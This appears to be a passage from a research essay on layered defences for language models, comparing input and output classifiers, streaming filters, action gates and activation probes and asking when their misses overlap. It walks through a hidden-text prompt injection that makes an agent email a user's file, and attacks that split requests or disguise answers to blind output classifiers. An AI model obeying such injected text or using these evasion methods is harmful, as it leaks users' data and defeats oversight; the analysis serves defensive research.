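None of these four surveys has a category for depriving the attacker of information. In Hong and colleagues' scheme, a decoy answer would count as output processing, as would a filter that deletes a recipe. The omission doesn't show that such defences fail, because surveys cover only published methods. But it means that the usual division into input and output defences doesn't correspond to the division into soft-kill and hard-kill.

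### A hidden instruction in a web page

Prompt injection seems to fit the analogy better, because the hostile content comes from outside. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as involving a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model. The usual target is an agent, an AI model that can use tools such as a browser or an email account.

1. The attacker has put text on the supplier's web page telling any AI that reads it to email a certain file to a certain address. The text is white on a white background, so people don't see it.
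2. The agent opens the page, and its software places the page's text in the same prompt as the user's request.
3. The model predicts its next tokens from all of this text together, and may treat the attacker's sentence as an instruction.
4. The agent uses its email tool, which it already has permission to use, and the file leaves.

Fortune (2025) described attacks of this kind on AI browsers, in which invisible text could make an agent share a user's emails. The third step is possible because a language model has no built-in boundary between data and instructions, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it holds powers on the user's behalf and somebody else can get it to use them.

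These attacks can also have guidance in something close to the military sense. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides them into seven stages, from the injection to the harmful action. In between, the injected text may direct the agent to find out which files and tools it can reach. This resembles a missile with its own seeker, which needs no help from the launcher. Other attacks keep a link to the attacker. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) mentions one in which ChatGPT fetched updated instructions from pages that the attacker controlled on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Cutting off access to those pages would be almost literally jamming, since the first instruction would stay in place but the attacker could no longer steer the agent.

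The payload is harder to identify. McHugh divides an injection into seven components and uses "payload" for the instruction that the model executes. He compares it to shellcode, machine code that a hacker tricks a computer into running. But he also distinguishes the attacker's intent, the wording that conveys it, and the effect, which is what the product does. If the payload is the part that does the harm, it must be the effect, in this case the sending of the file, because the hidden sentence does nothing to a human reader or to an agent with no email tool.

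On that definition, the defended system again supplies the payload. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar division. It says an attack needs a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the source is the hidden text that the attacker supplies, and the sink is the email tool that the user has already provided.

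How well premise 3 fits depends on how "payload" is defined. If the payload is the action, a filter that deletes the hidden sentence removes the attacker's guidance but leaves the email tool working, much as soft-kill leaves a warhead live. A check on outgoing email acts on the payload, and the original mapping works fairly well. If the payload is the instruction, as McHugh has it, the same input filter destroys the payload on arrival and counts as hard-kill. McHugh has good reason to define it this way, because he wants analysts to label and compare attacks, and they often have only the text. For judging defences, though, it is better to define the payload as the action, since that is what the user needs to prevent.

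An input filter may also find nothing in the text that looks harmful. OpenAI reproduces an injection from 2025, written as a routine email about staff changes, that asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to a supposed compliance system. It worked in 50% of tests with one particular user request. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary usually miss attacks this well developed, because the task amounts to spotting a lie without the necessary context. Brodt and colleagues point out that such an attack may not need a jailbreak either, if the model would ordinarily perform the requested action. Sending a file, for example, is normal, and does harm in such an attack only because of who asked for it and who receives it.

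*AutoDojo* (2026) sorts defences against these attacks into three families. One leaves the hostile text in place but changes the prompt around it, for instance by marking which parts came from an untrusted source or by repeating the user's request afterwards. This is closer to soft-kill than filtering is, because the injected instruction reaches the model but may fail to steer it. Another family consists of filters, which drop or flag whatever they classify as an injection. The third restricts what the agent may do. These defences don't have to recognise the injection, but they need a clear account of what the user wanted done.

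Restricting the agent resembles armour more than either kind of active protection, because it limits the damage from whatever gets through. David C recommends one such restriction, that an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the stranger would. OpenAI also uses something closer to an interceptor. Its Safe Url check examines whether the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, and if so, either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

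Such a check has to come before the action because, as Hong and colleagues note, inspecting an output cannot undo what a tool has already done. An agent may send the file halfway through its task and then write an innocent summary of the supplier. A filter that reads only the summary would act too late, like an interceptor fired after the missile has hit.

### The best case for the original mapping

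A defender of premise 3 could concede most of this and still argue that soft-kill and input filtering are alike in an important way, because both act early and leave the dangerous capability intact. A missile that misses because of smoke still has a live warhead. After a filter blocks a prompt, the model can still write the recipe and the user still wants it. That user may take the same request to a less guarded model, much as the Exocets flew on to *Atlantic Conveyor*. On this view, an early defence always needs another behind it, closer to the point of harm.

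The advice is sound, but the second half of the comparison doesn't distinguish input filters from output filters. After an output filter blocks an answer, the model can write it again a minute later, and the user can go elsewhere, as with an input filter. To remove the capability, a developer would have to keep the knowledge out of the model or take the email tool away from the agent.

The part of the distinction that carries over is the difference between acting early and acting late. An input filter can save the computation of running the model, as Wang and colleagues point out, but it has to predict harm from a request that the attacker may have disguised. An output filter can examine the harmful text itself, although it has less time to act. This gives some reason to expect the two filters to miss different attacks, since a disguised request that gets past the input filter might still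 produce recognisably harmful text.

This reason is weaker than the one the comparison with tanks seemed to provide. A jammer and an interceptor can cover each other's gaps because they depend on different properties of the weapon. Two filters that both screen for harmful material are more like two interceptors with different ranges, and a kinetic penetrator could defeat both.

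## How input and output classifiers work, and what each misses

Premise 4 holds only if input and output filters fail on different attacks. The best-documented pair is the first generation of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025. Anthropic has since replaced this design, but the paper explains how the company built each filter and where each one failed.

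The paper covers two versions of the classifiers. Outside red-teamers attacked a prototype that guarded against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic then built a version for chemical weapons alone and tested it on a large set of automatically generated attacks. The prototype blocked far more harmless traffic, so a result from one version may not hold for the other.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

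Both filters start from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. The chemical-weapons version forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any chemical in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled category. It allows school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of baking. It also allows plainly harmful topics, such as building a bomb and faking an identity card. Anthropic wanted this filter to recognise only chemical weapons, so it is meant to let through other harmful content, such as a plan for a bank robbery.

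Anthropic turned the rules into training examples in four steps.

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes requests on each forbidden and allowed topic.
2. The same model writes answers to them.
3. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. Software translates and rephrases the examples and wraps some of them in known jailbreaks. A harmful request stays labelled as harmful whatever its disguise.

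The company also added harmless conversations written by contractors. If a new danger appears, developers can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

Including examples of allowed topics improved the filters' robustness to attacks by more than 40%, probably because it helped the filters learn the boundary between allowed and prohibited topics. A filter that can distinguish mustard from mustard gas can use a lower threshold, and so catch more attacks, without blocking text about mustard.

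### The input classifier

The input classifier is a language model that Anthropic trained further to detect harmful text. Software inserts the user's text into a template that describes the forbidden material and ends with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". The model predicts the next words, and the probability it gives to "harmful" is the score. This worked better than attaching a separate scoring component, perhaps because language models are first trained to predict the next word.

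The template also treats any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher or private language as harmful, whatever the coded message is about, along with text too garbled to understand. This rule will catch some people who just enjoy codes. Anthropic accepted that because the output classifier sees only the answer, and may be unable to judge it if it's in a code the user and the chatbot agreed on earlier.

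### An output classifier that predicts the ending

The score that the output classifier gives after each token is its estimate of the probability that the finished answer will be harmful.

Suppose a training answer has *n* tokens. Let *y* be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let *p*ₖ be the classifier's estimate after *k* tokens. Training adjusts the classifier to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

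*L* = *λN* + *B*(*y*, *p*₁) + *B*(*y*, *p*₂) + … + *B*(*y*, *p*ₙ)

*B* is the binary cross-entropy, a penalty for a wrong estimate. It equals −ln *p* when the answer is harmful and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is harmless. For a harmful answer, the penalty is about 0.11 for an estimate of 0.9 and about 2.30 for an estimate of 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The loss includes a penalty for every token, so predicting early whether an answer will be harmful reduces it. *N* measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Including it helps preserve the classifier's general language ability, and the constant *λ* sets the weight of *N* in the loss.

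Stopping an answer is final, and the training takes this into account. If the estimate reaches 0.95 at token 50 and falls to 0.1 by token 200, the system will already have stopped the answer at token 50. Anthropic therefore gradually replaced the current estimate in the loss with the highest estimate so far. The change was gradual because using the highest estimate from the start made learning unstable, since only one token in each answer then affected the training.

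This training still has a weakness, because the loss compares every estimate with the label for the whole answer. If two equally common answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, the classifier can't tell them apart during that paragraph. The loss therefore pushes its estimate toward 0.5 even though nothing harmful has appeared. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes this problem and a later detector trained with a different loss. That loss gives most weight to the tokens where the detector's estimate of harm is highest, so the detector can rate the shared paragraph as harmless with little penalty.

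In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) instead train their filter, StreamGuard, to predict from the beginning of an answer how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. They have four language models continue the beginning several times, score each finished version for harm, and train the filter to predict the average score. An opening such as "The" gets a low score because most continuations are harmless, while the first half of a sentence about building a bomb gets a high score before any instructions appear.

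### Whether the stop comes in time

To find out how much a user might read before the stop, Sharma and colleagues tested the later version on 10,000 outputs from attacks. The two filters together blocked 96.70% of them. Where only the output classifier had acted, the researchers cut the answer where it would have stopped and had a language model judge what the user would have seen. The model rated this text harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. About 330 attacks went unblocked, so late stops add considerably to the failures.

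The software around a classifier can fail too. In the test of the prototype, one red-teamer seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. This was because of a fault in the deployment, which let through up to 128 more tokens, about a paragraph, after the output classifier had flagged an answer. That is enough for a good deal of technical detail. Because the classifier had detected the harm correctly, Sharma and colleagues counted no universal jailbreak against the prototype. However, Anthropic later wrote, in a summary of the first generation, that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, did produce one.

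Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard's timing on 813 unsafe answers from a public collection. Its largest version stopped 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. "On time" meant that StreamGuard stopped the answer by the end of the sentence in which the harm began, so a user might still have seen part of that sentence. These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's, because the 813 answers did not come from people trying to evade StreamGuard.

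Developers can stop output earlier if they accept more false positives. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the worst of the sampled continuations instead of the average, it stopped 95.1% on time. But on a test of harmless answers that contain alarming words, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

An early stop can also mean that a filter is reacting to keywords rather than predicting harm. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the first harmful token in each of 300 unsafe answers. Two existing streaming filters tended to stop well before that point, which suggests that they were reacting to keywords. Such filters would also stop harmless answers on the same subject. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming filters block sensitive but harmless answers and are weaker against jailbreaks because they judge an answer without the text that comes next.

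The system can avoid much of the leakage by not showing text until a filter has checked it. *SentGuard* (2026) does this sentence by sentence. While the filter checks one sentence, the chatbot writes the next, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. A company could also hold back the entire answer, which would give the filter the full context but make the user wait longer. If a filter stops an answer after the user has seen part of it, that is therefore partly because the company chose a shorter wait. A tank crew can't delay an incoming missile while it decides how to respond.

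### What the filters block by mistake

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so its resistance to red-teamers is weak evidence of how well a usable product would resist them. The later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic did this mainly by adding allowed topics, resetting the thresholds and varying the training examples more.

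The topic a filter covers probably explains part of the difference. When Anthropic applied its improved methods to the prototype's broader set of weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. But separate filters have since become more precise. Cunningham and colleagues report that a newer pair with the same design refused 0.073% of real traffic.

These averages are low partly because most people never ask about chemistry, and the filters would block a research chemist far more often than the overall figure implies. Sharma and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder science test. In a sample of real chemistry conversations, Claude refused 3.6% and the filters blocked another 3.4%. Larger classifiers produced fewer false positives at the same robustness, which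 suggests that the smaller ones were not good enough at chemistry.

### The same answer to a different prompt

The best evidence for premise 4 comes from tests of the later version. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attacks with disguises they had not used in training, expecting both classifiers to do worse on them. The input classifier lost some accuracy, but the output classifier did better than it had on the familiar attacks.

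They suggest two reasons. First, the new disguises changed the wording of the prompts but often not of the answers, so an attack that was new to the input classifier often looked familiar to the output classifier. Second, some disguises led the chatbot to give muddled answers, which looked more suspicious, though this is a hypothesis from preliminary experiments. If both are right, the filters fail differently because a disguise on the request often doesn't carry over to the answer. That has little to do with the difference between soft-kill and hard-kill defences.

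OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two prompts given to o3, a model OpenAI had trained to refuse requests with harmful intent. Both asked for the electrical details needed to ignite a fireworks material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request was written like a technical exercise, but refused when it was put more bluntly. The information would have been equally useful to a bomb-maker in either case.

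OpenAI's alternative was to train the model on the safety of its answers. One scoring model gives each answer a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, another gives a helpfulness score *h* on the same scale, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because it is unhelpful, so the model learns to offer general advice or a safer alternative when it can't answer fully.

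Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with safe-completion training was safer on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. The difference was larger between released models. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 is also newer and more capable, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

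Safe completion changes the chatbot itself, so it is not an output filter, and its scoring models see the prompt as well as the answer. But the fireworks example shows why checking answers can work where checking requests fails. Rewording the prompt changed the user's apparent intent, while the dangerous details stayed the same. Safe completion can also leave out the dangerous part and still answer the rest, which a filter cannot do. This is roughly like a hard-kill interceptor weakening a warhead without stopping it.

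### Input classifiers tested alone

In August 2026, LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six freely available input classifiers, which screen only the request. The French company Mistral had released one of them a few days earlier (*Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026). The test had 33 biology tasks with a concealed threat, such as a disguised pathogen genome, and 40 routine research tasks.

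| Classifier | Threats caught | Routine research blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting | 24% | More than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, but a filter that blocked 55% of everything at random would also catch about 55% of the threats. Shieldstral did worse than chance because it tended to score routine tasks as more dangerous than the threats. The routine tasks that the classifiers blocked most often all mentioned a well-known disease or hazard, such as malaria or Ebola. Legitimate research triggered Llama Guard 4's category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times, while real threats triggered it only 3 times. Llama Guard 4 caught most of the threats under a category for misuse of computer code, apparently because they came with scripts or data files.

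LatchBio sells biosecurity testing and has an interest in finding such failures, and 73 tasks is a small sample. Most of the classifiers were built for general moderation, and recognising a disguised genome takes expert knowledge. The results are therefore weak evidence about a specialised filter like Anthropic's. They do support the idea that an input classifier can flag researchers more readily than attackers, because researchers mention diseases openly and attackers have reason not to.

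An output filter might have caught some of the threats that these classifiers missed, but LatchBio did not test any. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, Artificial Analysis also expects output filters to catch cases where an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer. But the comparison it ran with the chip company NVIDIA used 7,232 prompts and no answers, so neither test can settle premise 4.

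Results for complete AI systems give some reason to doubt that adding layers of safeguards corrects the tendency to mistake a sensitive subject for a dangerous purpose. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), the larger benchmark from which LatchBio took its tasks, measured refusals by commercial models with all their safeguards in place. The models refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks, and between 1% and 62% of tasks with a hidden threat. Almost every system refused routine tasks more often than those with a hidden threat. Some of these systems probably include output filters, but the companies don't reveal which safeguard refused a request, so the benchmark can't show whether the output filters made this mistake.

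### Attacks that blind the output filter

An output classifier has an advantage against unfamiliar prompts, but attackers can remove it. Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses that testers found in a system with separate input and output classifiers.

An attacker can split a harmful request into pieces that look innocent separately and spread them across a long input. The input classifier may miss the request, but the chatbot can put the pieces together and answer it. If the answer is in plain language, the output classifier still has a good chance of catching it.

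The other weakness is that an attacker can ask the chatbot to disguise its answer, for example by giving dangerous things innocent names. A classifier can learn to detect some disguises from the answer alone, such as text in a standard computer encoding. But if the key to the answer is only in the prompt, an output classifier that never sees the prompt lacks the information it needs, and a larger classifier or more training would help little.

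This reverses the roles in the tank analogy, where the defender uses soft-kill measures such as smoke against the attacker. Here the attacker uses a code to hide the model's output from the defender's output filter. Anthropic foresaw this and so trained the input classifier to block ciphers and private codes. Blocking them is like destroying the enemy's smoke launchers so that the tank's own sensors keep a clear view. The two filters therefore do have separate jobs here, but not the ones described in premise 3.

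This division of labour makes the output classifier depend on the input classifier. If the input classifier misses the attempt to set up a code, the output classifier may be unable to interpret the answer. The attacks that get past the input classifier in this way are therefore the ones that the output classifier is least likely to stop.

Taken separately, the two weaknesses support premise 4, because a scattered request mainly gets past the input filter and a disguised answer mainly gets past the output filter. But an attacker can combine them in one prompt, and Cunningham and colleagues report that testers did so. Anthropic responded by replacing the input classifier with one that classifies the answer together with its prompt.

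### What a disguise costs the attacker

A chatbot that has to piece together a request and disguise its reply has less capacity left for the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. The model normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack that scattered the request and disguised the answer, and to 49% under another. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. Neither attack used a disguise that depended on the prompt, which is the hardest kind for an output filter, so the tests did not measure how much that kind lowers accuracy.

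Such losses in accuracy protect the public even when the filters fail, because a would-be weapon-maker needs reliable answers. How long this protection will last is disputed. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), which gave the effect its name, found that accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by up to 91% under PAIR, an automated attack that revises its prompts after each reply. Other jailbreaks caused almost no loss, and more capable models did not lose less accuracy.

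More recent results from Anthropic contradict that last finding, at least for Claude. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, given the maximum time to think, lost 7.7%. Measured the same way, the two earlier attacks reduced Opus 4's accuracy by about 56% and 34%. Most of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which stronger models decode better, and this partly explains their smaller losses. *The Jailbreak Tax* used different models and attacks, so both papers may be right about what they tested.

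Jailbreaks still make models perform worse on some kinds of work. Across the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and by 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment with a longer, multi-step task, they reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average. Making a weapon also takes many steps, so a disguise may hamper a real attacker more than the multiple-choice results suggest. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe.

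The trend also weakens the evidence for premise 4. One of the two explanations for the output classifier's success against unfamiliar prompts was that disguising the prompts made the answers visibly worse. If a model answers disguised prompts well, the classifier has less to detect. The other explanation was that the answers still looked familiar, but an attacker can change that by having the model disguise its answer too.

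## Whether the two filters miss the same attacks

An attacker who scatters a request and also disguises the answer can beat both filters with one prompt. Premise 5, that using both filters cuts risk far more than improving either one, therefore depends on how often the two miss the same attack. The filters' average miss rates aren't enough to judge the premise, because two pairs with nearly the same averages can perform very differently.

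### Why multiplying the averages goes wrong

Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the input filter misses a particular attack *x*, and *b*(*x*) the chance that the output filter misses it. Whether a filter misses *x* is a matter of chance because a description of an attack leaves some details open, such as the exact wording of the prompt and of the model's answer.

Suppose that for any given attack, a miss by one filter makes a miss by the other no more or less likely. Both then miss *x* with probability *a*(*x*) × *b*(*x*). The share of all attacks that both miss is the average of this product, weighted by how common each attack is. With E for such an average:

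P(both miss) = E[*ab*]

The covariance of *a* and *b* measures whether they tend to be high for the same attacks. It is the average of (*a* − E[*a*]) × (*b* − E[*b*]), which multiplies out to E[*ab*] − E[*a*]E[*b*]. Rearranging gives:

P(both miss) = E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

The first term is the usual multiplication rule for independent layers. It is correct only when the covariance is zero, for example when one filter is equally likely to miss every attack. If the attacks that are hard for one filter are also hard for the other, the covariance is positive and the rule underestimates how often an attack gets past both.

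Suppose 90% of attacks are plain requests and 10% are disguised. The table pairs one input filter with each of two output filters. Output filter A has the same weaknesses as the input filter. Output filter B is worse at catching answers to plain requests but good at catching answers to disguised ones.

| | Input filter | Output filter A | Output filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses on plain attacks | 5% | 5% | 13% |
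| Misses on disguised attacks | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Average misses | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| Joint misses predicted by multiplying | – | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Actual joint misses with the input filter | – | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| Success rate of an attacker who always disguises | 80% | 64% | 4% |

With filter A, the share of attacks that get past both filters is actually 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6.6%, about four times the prediction. Halving the input filter's misses would leave 6.25%, slightly less than adding filter A does, so premise 5 fails for this pair. Even 6.6% understates the risk, since an attacker who always uses a disguise succeeds 64% of the time.

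Filter B has almost the same average miss rate as filter A, but filter B and the input filter together miss only about 1% of attacks. That is below the product of their two averages because their miss rates have negative covariance. A developer using the input filter alone would have to cut its miss rate by a factor of almost 13 to do as well. Disguising the attack is still the attacker's best option, but it now works only 4% of the time.

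### The same problem in redundant software

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, asked when such versions would fail independently. They let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input *x*. Two versions chosen at random then both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)², so over all inputs:

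P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The variance, Var(*θ*), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that comes up is equally hard. Versions written by teams that never speak to each other will therefore still fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates predicts. If one version fails, the input was probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too. The input filter and filter A are an example, since they have the same miss rate as each other on each type of attack.

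*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that use different methods. An input that is hard with one method may be easy with another, so their model replaces the variance of difficulty with the covariance between difficulty under each method, which can be negative. Using different methods made joint failures less likely in the model.

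In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) applied the formula to pairs of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of attack. They describe "tailored diversity", in which designers make each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others. Filter B is tailored in this sense. It also follows that the two detectors with the best individual records may not make the best pair.

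Nobody can measure *a*(*x*) for every possible attack, so Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates separately for each type. These rates also put an upper limit on what the pair misses, even if the filters don't miss independently within a type. The pair can't miss more of a type than the better filter for that type misses alone. For the input filter and filter B, that limit is 5% of plain attacks and 5% of disguised ones, so 5% overall. For the input filter and filter A, it is 12.5% overall, the same as for either filter alone.

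### Four success rates from Anthropic

Anthropic's first-generation classifiers provide a partial test. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the prompts from their prototype's red-teaming against the model with different safeguards in place. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained at least half the detail that a model without safety training would typically give.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
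|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low partly because red-teamers changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, and so often received answers to different questions.

The output classifier missed a quarter of the successful attacks that reached it (0.5% out of 2%), so *c* in the earlier comparison is 25%. Adding it was a substantial gain, equivalent to cutting the input classifier's misses to a quarter of what they were. This is still weak support for premise 5, because the comparison doesn't hold false positives fixed. The output classifier presumably blocked more harmless requests, and a stricter input classifier might have achieved some of the same gain by doing the same.

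We can't tell from these figures whether the two classifiers missed attacks independently, because the output classifier wasn't reported on its own. If the output classifier alone had reduced the success rate from 14% to 3.5%, it would have missed a quarter of all attacks, the same share as it missed among those that got past the input classifier, and the misses would be independent. If it had reduced the rate to 1%, it would have missed only 7% of all attacks, and its 25% miss rate on those that got past the input classifier would be a sign of shared weaknesses. If it had reduced the rate only to 7%, it would have missed half of all attacks but only a quarter of those that the input classifier missed, and the two would complement each other like the input filter and filter B.

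Two facts suggest that the filters share some weaknesses. Red-teamers had to get answers to ten questions, and only four of their reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the question that was hardest to get answered, while more than 30 did for the easiest. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, such differences in difficulty make it more common for both filters to miss the same attack, although these counts describe the whole system and not each classifier. Anthropic also built both of the prototype's classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were guarding. That common origin could cause both to fail at once, just as a shared radar could cause both of a tank's defences to fail.

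### Rules and language models as gates

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, made the kind of comparison that Anthropic's figures don't allow, though for a different task. The filters are gates that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they happen. Yang used 1,119 labelled examples, including 560 actions that a gate should block. One gate consists of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of the action. The others are language models, called judges, that read the action and give a verdict.

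| Pair | Misses when used alone | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Multiplication works well for the first pair and badly for the second. To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the same result. If *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the square root of the product of the two separate rates, the number is:

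*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

A pair scores 2 if its members miss independently, and 1 if they have equal miss rates and always miss together. Pairs of judges scored about 1.2 to 1.6, and choosing the second judge from a different company made little difference. The rules combined with any of the judges scored about 1.8 to 2.1. On the same scale, the input filter scores 1.3 with filter A and 2.2 with filter B.

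Yang also tested the effect of improving one layer by adding rules for cloud services. The new rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But they caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed, so improving one filter doesn't always improve the whole system.

The near-perfect prediction for the rules and a judge is based on only seven joint misses, and Yang's statistical tests could not establish that the two are independent. On a separate set of examples, mostly from areas the rules didn't cover, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. A layer that misses half of what it should block lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if its errors are independent. Nobody was trying to evade the gates, but an attacker who knew the rules could word an action so that it matched none of them.

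### Errors that language models share

The overlap between judges fits other evidence that language models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions, including a collection covering 71 models. In that collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

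If this pattern holds for filters, then as two classifiers improve, each will miss fewer attacks, but a larger share of those misses will be attacks that both miss. The evidence is indirect because Kim and colleagues measured whether two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A filter can miss an attack only by letting it through, so the relevant measure for filters is how often both miss the same attack.

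*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Filters bought from three companies may therefore be less varied than they seem, at least if all three are language models that read the same text.

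A second opinion can still help when errors are correlated, but it matters how the opinions are combined. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Someone answering the questions can't take advantage of this without knowing which model to trust. A filtering system can make more use of it by blocking whenever any filter raises an alarm, so one correct filter is enough to stop an attack. However, the system then also blocks on every filter's false alarms.

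Safeguards can also fail for the same reason even when they are different kinds of program. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven general ways they can fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the failures are shared. For example, a technique can fail because a developer won't accept the loss of performance it requires. A company could weaken both of its filters for the same reason, since each uses computing time and blocks some legitimate users.

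Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, which they think is promising because it differs from the techniques they studied. Anthropic's four success rates are consistent with this view. Safety training stopped only about an eighth of the attacks that worked without it, but the input classifier stopped six-sevenths of the rest.

### Reading the model's internal state

A filter can also examine something other than text. As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that carry information about the text so far. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates:

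*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations. The probe learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* from labelled examples. It multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds *b*. The function *σ* turns the total into a probability of harm.

The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

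They tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not gone into training the classifiers. They compared it with two separate language-model classifiers, one about a third the size of the other, and set all three to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

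The probe's scores also correlated less with the larger separate classifier's scores than the smaller separate classifier's did. This was a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two filters rank the same attacks from least to most suspicious. The lower value suggests that the probe picks up signs of harm that the separate classifiers don't, even though Anthropic trained all three on similar data.

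A correlation over all attacks doesn't directly measure joint misses, which are the attacks that score below both thresholds. A more useful result is that averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two separate classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they reported results on, which tends to make a combination look better than it is. But equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

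### Stage or evidence

Yang's gates all act at the same stage, reading a proposed action before the agent carries it out. These three classifiers also share a stage, since the probe and both separate classifiers assess an answer together with its prompt. Some combinations were still much better than others, and the better ones used different kinds of evidence, such as text patterns and a language model's judgement, or activations and text.

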